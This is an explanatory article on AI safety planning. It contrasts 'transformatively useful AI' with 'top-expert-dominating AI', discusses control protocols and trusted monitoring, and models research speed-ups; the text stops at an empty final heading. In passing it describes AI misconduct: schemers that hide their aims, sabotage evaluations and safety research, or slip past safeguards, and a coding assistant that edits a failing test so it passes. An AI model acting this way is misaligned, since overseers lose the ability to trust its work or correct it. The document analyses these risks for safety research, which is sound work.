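# Transformatively useful AI and top-expert-dominating AI: two capability thresholds and the gap between them

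## Why safety planning distinguishes two levels of AI capability

Some AI safety researchers distinguish two levels of capability when they plan for systems more powerful than today's. Transformatively useful AI, the lower level, can do a great deal to make later AI less dangerous. Top-expert-dominating AI, the upper level, outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task a person can do at a computer.

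Safety planning distinguishes the level at which AI can help greatly with safety from the level at which people can no longer check its work or contain it. The order in which AI reaches these levels matters. If it becomes helpful first, developers may get a period in which they can use it to work on the dangers of its successors. Otherwise, any AI capable enough to help greatly will already be too capable to use safely. Researchers disagree about how long a period of helpful, controllable AI would last and whether AI companies would use it well.

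### Misalignment, scheming and the defences against them

An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Many cases are minor, such as a coding assistant that edits a failing test instead of repairing the code, and a reviewer who reads the change will probably notice. Safety planners worry more about scheming, in which an AI hides its aims and works against its overseers in order to gain power later. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explain in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024) that scheming is hard to deal with because a scheming AI would conceal its misalignment, sabotage the experiments that assess it and look for ways round the safety measures. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence that an AI has sound aims, since a schemer that recognised the test would also pass.

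Developers have reason to plan for AIs that scheme as long as they cannot rule scheming out, even if they don't believe it will happen. In early 2024, Greenblatt and Shlegeris knew of only one way to rule it out confidently, which was to show that a model was not capable enough to be a plausible schemer. That argument stops working as models become more capable.

Developers have two lines of defence. Alignment means making sure that the AI is not scheming and, in the wider sense many researchers use, that it tries to do what people intend. Containment, which the literature calls control, means keeping the AI from causing a catastrophe even if it is misaligned. In April 2024, the host of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, contrasted AIs that do not want to take over the world with AIs that could not do it even if they tried.

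In practice, much of containment resembles auditing. Redwood Research tried out one arrangement in a simple programming experiment. A strong model that the researchers did not trust wrote code, a weaker model that they trusted rated how suspicious each piece looked, and a human auditor examined the most suspicious 2 per cent. Greenblatt and Shlegeris compare the approach to the way a careful company handles security. The company can't guarantee that every employee is honest, so it sets up its systems to keep a few dishonest employees from doing much harm.

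The main reason for having both defences is that a scheming AI has to get past both before it can cause a catastrophe. Containment and alignment also require different evidence. To assess containment, a developer needs to know what the AI can do, and a red team (people who play the attacker) can search for ways through the safeguards. To assess alignment, the developer needs to know what the AI is trying to do, and its behaviour can be misleading about that. This is why Greenblatt and Shlegeris object to colleagues who call a system "aligned" when they mean that it is safe. If a system is safe only because people are watching it, it may become unsafe when they stop.

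Whether containment works, though, depends on how capable the AI is. Containment weakens as the gap grows between the strongest AI in use and the labour that a developer can trust, meaning people and weaker AIs. An auditor who can follow a piece of code, even slowly, has some chance of finding a flaw that the AI planted there. If a team of experts could not understand the code after months of study with good tools, reading it would offer no protection. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept this, and expect that developers of such wildly superhuman AI would have to rely on alignment or on some other method that does not yet exist.

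### Why AI research matters more than other uses of AI

An AI that surpasses every chemist or every tax lawyer might still matter less to safety planning than one that does the work of an AI company's research staff. This is because AI that is good at AI research creates a feedback loop: it helps produce better AI, which is then better at AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create far more advanced systems within months, even if the company acquired no more computing power.

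They think two obstacles would slow progress, though both have plausible workarounds. A fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and training a new generation of AI can take months. But better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so each round of improvement might shorten the next.

The effect on safety depends on who does the safety work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith describes the scenario that frightens him most, in which large amounts of fast AI labour make AI more capable while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few. Unless safety turns out to need very little labour, or developers hold back, those people will not finish in time. Avoiding this outcome is the main reason to want AI's help with safety research. Capability and safety research require many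 of the same skills, such as writing code and running experiments on models, but AI may not speed up both equally.

Scientists have speculated about self-improving machines for decades, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In 2024 a group of international scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed as a red line that no AI should improve itself or other AIs without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) addresses the unsettled question of what would make such approval meaningful. By January 2026, according to Toner and colleagues, AI systems had become increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, and some observers took this as evidence that full automation was coming.

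### Where the two terms come from

Greenblatt and Shlegeris introduced the lower level, transformatively useful AI, in their post of 24 January 2024. They define it as AI capable of substantially reducing the risk from the AIs that come after it. They needed the term to specify which AIs their argument covered. They argued that developers could probably contain the earliest AIs whose labour would change the outlook for everything later, but did not claim that developers could contain arbitrarily powerful AI. A claim about weak AI alone would have been of little interest. The definition does not require the AI to be trustworthy. A transformatively useful AI can also be a schemer, and they designed their safeguards for that case.

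Greenblatt introduced the upper level in December 2024, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TEDAI, is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks doable by remote work, at higher speed and comparable cost. He wanted a way to specify how capable an AI he had in mind in conversations about misalignment, a different purpose from that of the January post. He proposed describing an AI by how much it speeds up the labour of AI researchers. A "3x AI" or "10x AI" is worth as much to an AI company as having its employees work three or ten times faster. This scale becomes less helpful once people have little left to contribute, so he added TEDAI to mark the point at which human cognitive labour is obsolete. He placed "very generally superhuman" AI above TEDAI, but thought it very hard to say anything about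 AI at that level.

The two terms therefore originated separately. "Transformatively useful" describes an AI's effect, a reduction in later risk, while "top-expert-dominating" compares an AI with people. How far apart the two thresholds are depends on facts about AI and safety research, which the definitions don't settle. An AI might reduce later risk substantially while remaining well below the best experts at most things, or safety research might be so demanding that only an AI close to expert level could make much difference to it.

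Planners have since put thresholds of both kinds into a single timetable. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible AI company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months. In the plan, the critical period starts when AI is worth roughly a threefold speed-up of research labour, because at about that point AI is likely to become very useful for safety work and scheming is likely to become a serious concern. Later the company stops making its AI more capable and uses most of its lead for safety work. It then hands over virtually all further work on later systems to AI, including the strategic decisions, without people being able to check it.

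### What a single label hides

Much public discussion uses one label, "human-level AI" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), for both levels. Greenblatt notes that some definitions of AGI are equivalent to TEDAI but others set a different threshold, and he preferred a new term with a precise meaning. A more serious problem is that "human-level" suggests AI approaches human ability in every area at once, but AI has never developed that way. For example, Go programs that could beat the strongest professionals had blind spots that moderately strong players learned to exploit.

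Greenblatt expected a 3x AI, one that triples a safety team's output, to be roughly as smart as a junior engineer, with enormous knowledge, speed and persistence, but to look "really dumb in certain ways". In a hypothetical team of ten, such an AI might write the code for an experiment in twenty minutes, run forty variants overnight and have a summary ready by morning. It might also report a striking result that comes entirely from a mislabelled data file, a mistake any of the ten would have spotted. When one of them points it out, the AI might change a different file and leave the mislabelled one as it was.

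This AI is not "human-level" in any ordinary sense, because it fails at things its human colleagues find easy, and it is nowhere near TEDAI. But the team now does in four months what used to take a year, and if the work is of the right kind, it may make later AI much safer. Whether a threefold speed-up counts as transformative is debatable. Greenblatt and Shlegeris had in mind something closer to a thirtyfold speed-up of research, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Either way, transformative usefulness depends on how the AI's help affects later risk, so an AI can qualify despite serious gaps in its abilities.

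A planner whose only label is "AGI" can make two opposite mistakes. If she doesn't plan to use AI's help until AGI arrives, she will have no projects ready when transformatively useful AI arrives earlier. If she concludes that AGI is here because AI accounts for most of the team's output, she may stop checking its work when checking is both possible and badly needed.

People also misapply arguments about one level to the other. There is a good argument that people could not contain an AI far beyond every human expert, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris agree with it. But it does not follow that ten competent people could not contain the assistant with the mislabelled file. Nor would a perfect record of containing that assistant show that the same safeguards would work against TEDAI.

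### The argument that the gap is usable

Many people hope that AI will help solve the problems of AI, not only the researchers who use these two terms. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes a common version of this plan, which is to build an AI that is at least expert at AI research, have it solve the alignment problem, and then deploy safe AGI. The plan is attractive because AI research is a narrower task than general intelligence, so an AI that does only research might be easier to make safe. The essay concludes that the plan will not work as stated, in part because there will be no clear interval between the AI that does research and what follows it.

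Set out in terms of the two levels, the argument has three premises:

1. AI that helps greatly with safety will arrive before AI that humans cannot contain.
2. The help of that earlier AI can make expert-level AI trustworthy.
3. There is enough time between the two levels to do this work, and developers will spend it on safety.

The premise about order concerns levels of capability, not dates. It also refers to AI that humans cannot contain, which is not by definition the same as TEDAI. An AI might become uncontainable before it beats the experts at everything, for instance if it were extraordinarily good at hacking but still mediocre at biology. A careful company might also manage to contain an AI that already matched its best staff. The argument needs a range of capability in which AI is both useful enough to matter and weak enough to contain.

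Containment keeps AI safe only for a while, so the argument needs a premise about trust. As AI improves, people become too slow to review its work and the safeguards weaken, so at some point a developer has to rely on the AI's own good conduct. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends handing over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, and preferably not qualitatively more capable than top human experts. People would have to produce, with a great deal of supervised AI labour, one generation of roughly expert-level AI that deserves trust. That generation would take on the alignment of the next, so people would not have to work out how to align a superintelligence themselves.

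The premise about time depends on how long a company's lead is and how the company uses it. A company can wait only until a rival's equally capable AI creates the same danger. If the company let the feedback loop in AI research run, it could also move from useful AI to uncontainable AI very quickly. Even a year's lead doesn't help if the company spends it training more capable models without making anything safer.

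## What makes an AI transformatively useful

Redwood Research defines transformatively useful AI as any AI "capable of substantially reducing the risk posed by subsequent AIs if fully deployed", probably by speeding up research and some other tasks by a large factor, "perhaps 30x". Which AIs qualify depends on how one interprets several of these words.

### The terms of the definition

Greenblatt and Shlegeris list transformative usefulness as a property of an AI's capabilities, so an AI can be transformatively useful even if no one uses it.

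The phrase "if fully deployed" also separates what a model can do from how it is actually used. An AI company might run a trained model in only a handful of trials because it distrusts the model or is short of computers. The model would still be transformatively useful if running it at scale on the right tasks would cut the risk. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes a similar level of capability with two conditions. Developers have to succeed in getting the AI to perform as well as it can, and they have to be willing to use a lot of computing power on the work, though he doesn't specify how much.

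There is no agreed threshold for "substantially". Reducing the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent would surely count, and reducing it from 20 to 19 per cent probably would not. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think that an AI able to drastically speed up a list of safety projects, described below, could drastically reduce risk, but an AI might fall well short of that and still qualify as transformatively useful.

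The phrase "subsequent AIs" limits which risks count. An AI that designs a malaria vaccine saves lives, but that doesn't make it transformatively useful. Being harmless doesn't qualify an AI either, because the risk in question comes from later AIs, including those that other companies build. In a footnote, Greenblatt and Shlegeris extend the definition to include risk from AIs that have already escaped, so an AI that could track down an older model running on stolen computers might also count.

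The thirtyfold speed-up is a guess about how an AI would reduce risk, and an AI that reduced risk in some other way would also meet the definition.

### A threshold that moves with the problem

Greenblatt and Shlegeris give an example of what a thirtyfold speed-up would achieve. Suppose a company would need 30 years of research without AI help to supersede all earlier human work, and needs three months to set up its safety measures. An AI that speeds up research 30 times reduces the 30 years to one, so the whole job takes 15 months. An AI that speeds up research 3,000 times finishes the research in a few days, but the company still needs the three months. The far more powerful AI saves only about a year and may be much more dangerous.

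The example also shows how much depends on the 30 years, which is a made-up figure. The speed-up that a company needs is:

required speed-up = years of work remaining ÷ (years available − years of set-up)

If the company has two years and spends three months on set-up, it has 1.75 years for research. With three years of work remaining, it would need an AI that speeds up research about 1.7 times. With 30 years remaining, it would need a speed-up of about 17 times, and with 300 years, about 170 times.

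This calculation is too simple in at least two ways. It assumes that AI speeds up all research work evenly, and it ignores the value of unfinished work, although half a research programme might reduce the risk considerably. But it shows why the same model could be transformatively useful in one world and not in another. If researchers discovered a reliable test for scheming, less work would remain and a weaker AI would be enough. If later AI turned out to pose almost no risk, no AI could be transformatively useful, because there would be almost no risk to reduce. A benchmark score alone therefore can't show whether an AI is transformatively useful, since that also depends on the size of the risk and how much work remains to reduce it.

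People can also lower the threshold by preparing for particular uses of AI. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that they can bring these uses forward by collecting training data, building benchmarks, persuading companies to set aside computing power and getting institutions ready to adopt the tools. This might gain years for neglected uses, but only weeks or months for the most commercially attractive ones, because the market will develop those anyway. When AI is improving quickly, even a few months could decide whether a protective capability arrives before the dangerous one it is meant to counter.

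### Karnofsky's list of helpful work

Greenblatt and Shlegeris cite examples of this work from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy. He imagined a leading AI company, which he called Magma, and an international agency that monitors AI developers, and listed six kinds of work they could use safe AI systems for.

Alignment research is probably the most important of these. AI already does parts of it. Carlsmith mentions models that grade outputs during training, label the neurons of a neural network and monitor another model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. These jobs don't require great breadth, but taking over the research as a whole would require most of the abilities of a good researcher, because the AI would have to think of ideas, criticise them, choose experiments, run them and interpret the results. Karnofsky imagined the company using safe systems to align stronger ones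 and sharing its methods with other developers. The agency might then require everyone's systems to do as well in alignment tests as the best methods allow.

Security work means finding and repairing software flaws before a hostile AI or a thief can exploit them. An AI could do this well while knowing little beyond computers, so it is the narrowest work on the list. Carlsmith thinks AI could radically improve the security of the world's software if, among other things, it could mathematically prove enough code secure.

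Karnofsky also wanted safe AI to be used throughout the economy, so that a dangerous AI would have to compete with it for money and influence. He called this hardening. A single product, such as a bookkeeping assistant, could be narrow, but hardening depends on many products or a very versatile system. Carlsmith doubts that safety researchers should spend much effort on this. He also lists defences against specific attacks, including cheap, rapid tests for a biological weapon that a hostile AI might release. An AI would need considerable skill in biology to develop such tests.

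To detect dangerous systems, an AI would search the data available to the company or agency for signs of misaligned AI, which people could then expose and obstruct. A narrow program could recognise patterns that investigators already know. But if a misaligned system was clever and trying to hide, the searching AI would need some idea of what that system might do, which would require much broader ability.

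Enforcing agreements might involve checking that nobody builds models above a certain capability level without passing safety tests. Software that monitors the use of AI chips could do part of this without a broad range of abilities. Forethought suggests a more ambitious tool, an AI arms inspector that both sides could trust not to leak sensitive information. The inspector would have to understand a site well enough to notice if its owners were hiding something. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could also help a small group gain power over everyone else and keep it.

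Strategic advice requires the broadest ability. Karnofsky's "advisor AI" would suggest where the biggest dangers are likely to come from, or on what terms AI companies should collaborate or merge. Training an AI to give such advice is hard because nobody can quickly tell whether the advice is good. Training it to forecast is easier because, as Carlsmith notes, people can measure how accurate forecasts are and use the results to train the AI.

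Greenblatt and Shlegeris conclude that an AI would probably have to be quite generally capable to do all this. They expect the earliest very useful AIs to have broad knowledge and be able to make complicated plans, write software, reason about research, communicate well and understand their own situation. They also think these abilities would make such AIs dangerous without safeguards.

The definition does not require breadth, which is a prediction about the first AIs to qualify. Carlsmith points out that different kinds of help may need different levels of capability, so AI might assist with coordination before it can do alignment research. He also thinks it is misleading to look for a "pivotal act", a single dramatic action by which a powerful AI would save the world. Many smaller improvements, by many people and AI systems, could add up to the same reduction in risk.

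### Four difficult cases

A tool that only finds software flaws would probably not be transformatively useful by itself, although its narrowness does not rule it out. It might help a company protect its models from theft and make it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself to outside computers. Forethought adds that strong information security could limit the spread of powerful models, which might make it easier for developers to agree not to race. But someone has to repair the flaws before attackers find them too, and a company could fix every one and still not know whether its next model was scheming. A scheming model that already had permission to edit the company's code might not need a software flaw. The tool might still qualify if theft and escape accounted for most of the danger.

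An AI that speeds up capability research more than safety research is harder to classify. Suppose the next generation of AI is two years away and making it safe would take six years of research. A new model speeds up capability research tenfold and safety research threefold. If the company uses the model for both, the next generation arrives in about ten weeks, and by then the safety team has done about seven months' worth of work, compared with two years' worth without the model. If the company instead stops capability research and uses the model only for safety, the team finishes the six years' worth of work in two years, which is in time as long as no rival builds the next generation first.

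This model qualifies if "fully deployed" means fully used for work that reduces risk, but not if it means used for everything the company wants to speed up. The first reading fits the definition better because the definition concerns what an AI can do. Carlsmith contrasts the feedback loop in capability research with a second one, in which safe access to more capable AI helps people make its successors safe, judge how dangerous they are and hold back when necessary. A transformatively useful AI can strengthen either loop, and people decide how much of its labour goes to each.

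An AI with the necessary ability but hidden aims also qualifies, since the definition doesn't require trustworthiness, but getting its help is difficult. Carlsmith worries that an AI seeking power would do honest work on capability research but sabotage safety research, because it would not want the safety research to succeed. Such an AI might write a test for scheming that its successors were sure to pass. It still meets the definition because it could have written a sound test, but a company that relied on the flawed one might be worse off than a company with no test.

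Another AI might do no safety research and help mainly by giving people more time. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest that AI could present the evidence of risk clearly and help governments enforce their policies. It could also design restrictions that people would accept more easily, for instance through better ways of tracking computing power. Carlsmith adds that it could act as a negotiator or find ways for rivals to verify each other's promises.

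An AI that could delay the next generation of AI by two years might well qualify as transformatively useful, even if it was a poor programmer and knew little about neural networks. A safety team could use that time to do two more years of work at its ordinary pace, or six years' worth if some other AI tripled its speed. If nobody used the time, the delay would only postpone the risk. An AI that could secure a delay of only a few weeks would not qualify.

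### How this differs from "transformative AI"

The older term "transformative AI" refers to a different effect. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy used it in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, explained that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those associated with the Black Death or the two world wars.

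LessWrong's reference entry *Transformative AI* explains that the term refers to large effects on well-being, the global economy, state power and international security, not to specific capabilities. For transformatively useful AI, the only effect that matters is reducing the risk from later AI. An AI can also be transformatively useful before anyone has used it, whereas under Open Philanthropy's short definition, AI is transformative if it brings about a transition.

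An AI's economic impact is distinct from its usefulness for AI safety. Household robots and automated factories might transform the economy without making the next AI safer. A research model used inside a single company might produce the methods that keep later AI safe, with little effect on the rest of the economy.

What is worth preparing could depend on which of the two kinds of effect arrives first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes one possible future in which AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress. Most institutions would then be much as they are today, and preparing to automate safety research would be especially important. In another possible future, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. AI might then be able to do some of the work on Karnofsky's list, such as giving strategic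 advice and helping with agreements, before it could do much alignment research.

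## Measuring usefulness as a multiple of research speed

Testing a model isn't enough to establish whether it is transformatively useful, because that also depends on how much safety work remains. Greenblatt's scale of labour acceleration, proposed in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, comes closer to describing the AI itself. It measures how much the AI helps an AI company's staff.

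### How the definition works

An AI accelerates research labour by a factor of Y if it helps an AI company make more powerful AI as much as having its employees work Y times faster would. The managers of a company with a 5x AI should be indifferent between keeping it and trading it for staff who do five hours' work every hour. Greenblatt attaches several conditions to this comparison.

The sped-up employees have only the AI systems that were publicly available in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. This fixed baseline keeps the numbers comparable from year to year. If one model triples the value of the staff's labour and its successor doubles that, the successor is a 6x AI, even though staff who switch between them notice only a doubling.

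The company also gets a reasonable time to adapt, say, six months, and uses the AI widely. During that time it doesn't train the model further or find better ways to draw out its abilities, so the number measures the usefulness of the model it started with.

Greenblatt also caps the cost of running the AI at what the company spends on salaries. Without a cap, an AI that did excellent research at a thousand times the price of a person would count as a huge acceleration, although no company could afford to use it much. To keep things simple, Greenblatt leaves out research on computer hardware.

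A 10x AI is as useful as making the existing researchers think and type ten times faster. Ten times as many researchers would have to coordinate with one another and wait for the result of one experiment before starting another that depended on it. Faster researchers have neither problem, so a 10x AI is probably more useful than a tenfold increase in headcount.

To estimate Y, it is better to ask how much faster a researcher would have to work, across her whole job, before she would give up AI in exchange. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt points out that people naturally ask how long their current work would take without AI. That can overstate Y, because people with AI tools change what they work on. For example, a researcher might get an AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken her two days by hand. She is nearly a hundred times faster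 on that task, but without AI she would never have made the chart, and her research would hardly have suffered. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought that asking how long current work would take without AI might give answers of 3 to 20 for engineering work, when the better question gave about 1.6.

Surveys often leave it unclear which question people are answering. Anthropic reported that its researchers estimated one model made them roughly four times as productive, an estimate that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as likely overstated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it isn't clear what the number means. It might mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if, instead of having the model, all its technical employees worked four times as many hours without burning out, or something much weaker.

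Even the better question involves some guesswork. A commenter on the Redwood Research post points out that sped-up people would not do the same work as normal people with AI. Writing code by hand would still take them far more effort than having an AI write it, so they would write less code and do more of other things. This is why nobody can infer Y from the amount of code a company produces. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, considers an extreme case in which researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code is useful only in fixed proportion to the rest of their work (Kwa 2026). Even an AI that wrote code instantly could then at most double their output.

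### What Greenblatt expected of 3x and 10x AI

In December 2024 Greenblatt guessed what AI at two points on the scale would be like. A 3x AI would seem about as smart as someone in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior engineers, with the knowledge, speed and blind spots described earlier. It would do some of its work alongside a person in a code editor and some alone, on longer tasks, asking for help when it got stuck. He guessed it could handle tasks that take a person about four hours.

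A 10x AI would seem as smart as the median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic. It would keep the 3x AI's advantages and improve on some of them, but would still be somewhat less robust than a person. Its tasks might be about two days long, though he put three question marks after both this estimate and the one for the 3x AI.

A commenter expected a 3x AI to be smarter than Greenblatt described, because OpenAI's o3 model plausibly already seemed as smart as a 60th-percentile junior Google engineer. If the commenter was right, an AI can match Greenblatt's description without tripling anybody's labour. That would count against the description but not the scale, which is defined only by how useful the AI is.

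### From faster labour to faster progress

A 3x AI would not make AI progress three times as fast. Researchers improve algorithms and training methods, but progress also comes from buying more computers and using more data. Faster researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

Greenblatt's rough conversion allows for both. If s is the share of AI progress that comes from software and t is the share of the extra labour lost to shortages of computing power, then:

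overall speed-up = s × ((Y − 1)(1 − t) + 1) + (1 − s)

Here Y − 1 is the labour the AI adds to the original amount. Multiplying by 1 − t removes the part that is wasted, and adding 1 restores the original labour, which gives the new speed of software progress. This speed applies only to the share s of progress, while the remaining 1 − s continues at its old speed. The formula simplifies to 1 + s(Y − 1)(1 − t).

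Greenblatt set s at two fifths, which gives these results:

| Labour multiplier (Y) | Loss to computing limits (t) | Speed of software progress | Overall speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 25% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 39% | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 5.5 | 2.8 |

His best guesses were 1.6 for a 3x AI and 3.2 for a 10x AI. He stated a loss of about 25 per cent for the 3x AI. He didn't state the loss for the 10x AI, but 3.2 implies about 39 per cent.

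The loss rises with Y because the staff get faster while the number of computers stays the same. Suppose a team sets up 10 experiments a week and its computers could run 20. With a 3x AI, the team could set up 30, but 10 would have to wait, wasting half of the extra labour. With a 10x AI, it could set up 100, but 80 would have to wait, wasting almost 90 per cent of the extra labour. This example exaggerates the loss, because a sensible team would stop setting up experiments it could not run and spend the time designing better ones.

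Greenblatt compared the loss to tax brackets, since the fourth doubling of labour loses a larger share than the first, though he later conceded that the comparison may have been confusing. By his figures, going from a 3x AI to a 10x AI adds 7 units of labour but only 4 units of software progress, a loss of about 43 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how steeply the rate rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that computing power for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, so that adding more of one helps little without more of the other. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways around a shortage of computing power. Researchers could learn to predict more from small experiments, make each experiment more efficient, switch to approaches that need less computing power, or find improvements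 that need no experiments. Some delays have little to do with computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm really improved a model.

The result changes considerably under Greenblatt's own alternative assumptions. He also considered the square root of the labour multiplier a reasonable starting guess. If software progress speeds up by that amount, a 3x AI speeds up overall progress only 1.3 times and a 10x AI only 1.9 times. The share s is uncertain too. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he put the part of progress that comes from algorithms at perhaps 60 or 80 per cent, up from 40 per cent in his earlier post. If the losses stay at 25 and 39 per cent, a 3x AI then speeds up overall progress by 1.9 to 2.2 times and a 10x AI by 4.3 to 5.4 times.

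Kwa reports another rule from Greenblatt, that research speed grows roughly as labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. Under this rule, doubling research speed with the same computing power takes about 3.5 times as much labour. A model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) has a similar exponent for computing power, so quadrupling computing power doubles research speed.

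These disagreements are a good reason to label an AI by its labour multiplier. Two people may agree that a model is a 10x AI, yet one may expect overall progress to be twice as fast and the other five times as fast, because they disagree about computers and algorithms rather than about the model.

### Why a thirtyfold research speed-up is not a 30x AI

Redwood Research's original description of transformatively useful AI mentions speeding up research and some other tasks "perhaps 30x". This figure measures the speed of the research itself. In the accompanying example, a whole laboratory finishes 30 years of research in one year. Greenblatt's later scale measures a multiplier on labour, which is only one input to research, so the 30x figure does not mean three times as far along that scale as a 10x AI.

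If researchers never had to wait for computers, a thirtyfold research speed-up would need a 30x AI. If half of the extra labour went to waste, it would need a 59x AI. Under the rule with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, and with no additional computers, it would need an AI worth nearly 500 times the staff's labour. This last figure deserves little trust, because *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cautions that such models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour. Still, under both conversions, a thirtyfold research speed-up takes much more than a 30x AI when computing power is scarce.

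Greenblatt guessed that TEDAI might accelerate labour more than 30 times. If an AI had to speed up compute-heavy research thirtyfold to count as transformatively useful, it might not qualify until it was TEDAI or close to it, which would leave little or no gap between the two levels.

But the definition doesn't set that requirement, and a much smaller speed-up could be enough if little safety research remained. Whether the gap exists therefore depends a good deal on how much an AI that speeds up research by much less than 30x can contribute to safety research in particular.

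### Whether the multiplier carries over to safety research

Greenblatt's definition counts only usefulness for making AI more powerful, so it doesn't specify how useful a 10x AI would be to a safety team. In a footnote, Greenblatt says he expects his numbers to apply to other research if people can do it entirely on computers, its results are as measurable as those of AI research, and developers have optimised their AIs for it as much.

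Most technical safety research takes place on computers, but its results are harder to measure than those of capabilities research. An engineer who changes a training method can check whether the new model scores higher on a set of problems. A safety researcher who trains a model not to scheme has no such check, because a model that had only learned to hide its scheming would behave just as well.

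The difficulty of measurement also affects what AIs learn to do. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three metrics. It said that these mostly concern programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Greenblatt's impression in *My picture of the present in AI* was similar. He thought that AIs had not made much progress on tasks that are conceptually tricky or very hard to verify, and that their reasoning on these tasks tended to be sloppy.

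He added that sloppy code does little harm in much of AI research, because most experiments are small and self-contained. It may do more harm in safety research. If a capability experiment contains a bug, the new method will probably disappoint when the company tries it at a larger scale, but a bug in a test for scheming may lead the company to release a dangerous model and not find out why the test passed it until much later.

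A large speedup on one part of a project can produce a much smaller speedup overall. Suppose a safety team spends 60 per cent of its time building and running experiments and 40 per cent working out what to test and what the results mean. An AI speeds up the first kind of work 10 times and the second 1.5 times. A project that used to take 100 days now takes about 33, 6 for experiments and 27 for thinking, so the team works about three times as fast. Even if the AI built and ran experiments instantly, the team would work only 3.75 times as fast as before. The AI in the earlier example, which sped up capability research tenfold and safety research threefold, may therefore be quite typical.

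Some kinds of safety work are easier to measure than others. A red team that tries to get past a company's safeguards can count how often it succeeds, and a security engineer can show that a software flaw is real by exploiting it. Containment and security work is therefore closer than alignment work to the measurable research that Greenblatt had in mind. An AI might give people building a monitoring system the equivalent of ten extra hours of work per hour, but give much less to people trying to determine the monitored model's actual goals.

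Computing power may also limit capability and safety research differently. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company devotes half of its computing power to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research. With a tenth as much, the safety team could run short sooner, unless its experiments were much smaller. But managers can fix this more easily than they can make alignment measurable, because they decide how to divide the computing power.

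A developer who wants to know whether an AI is transformatively useful would therefore do better to estimate a separate multiplier for safety staff than to use the company-wide one.

### AI that trains other AI

A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised the most serious objection to the definition. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering, and companies train them partly by having earlier models write training data and grade the new model's answers. The commenter asked whether a company could have made equally capable models on the same budget if its employees had thought twice as fast but could not have used AI for these jobs.

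The commenter suspected that employees working at double speed could not have replaced the models. Even then, people couldn't write or grade answers on that scale, so the method might not work without AI, and the company would have had to find another, possibly much worse one. If so, the models that wrote and graded the answers were worth more to the company than doubling its employees' speed, and already counted as better than 2x AI. Yet they were fairly ordinary models, such as GPT-4.1, and nobody thought they had doubled the labour of AI research.

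Greenblatt replied that he meant to count only the acceleration of work that employees do or would typically do. He pointed out that "using AI to generate data", taken literally, could include reinforcement learning itself, in which a model produces answers and training rewards the good ones. He wanted to count only the cases where employees would otherwise have done the work themselves. He admitted that this made the definition less precise.

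He also offered the narrower alternative of measuring only research engineering. A 2x AI would then be one that is as useful for that work as doubling research engineers' productivity. This is easier to pin down, though he thought it would mean less in the longer term. Researchers could in principle measure it with uplift trials, which randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and compare the results, but METR (2026) ran into selection problems with such trials. METR hoped that shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, would get more participants to follow the rules.

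The commenter then gave a counterexample to the rule of counting only work that employees do or would typically do. An AI could be mediocre at employees' normal work but extraordinarily good at mass-producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which other models practise. It might speed up the employees' usual work by less than a factor of two, and so look harmless on Greenblatt's scale, but still set off a rapid intelligence explosion because the models trained on its output would improve so quickly.

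The commenter thought this unlikely in the short term and found Greenblatt's rule, though imprecise, probably reasonable for now. As a safeguard, the commenter suggested counting an AI as past the 2x mark if either it doubles the labour that people would otherwise do or overall AI progress becomes more than 1.5 times as fast. This brings back the dependence on computers and algorithms that Greenblatt wanted to avoid, but for a company that uses the scale as a warning, an occasional false alarm matters less than missing such an AI.

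### Comparison with other measures

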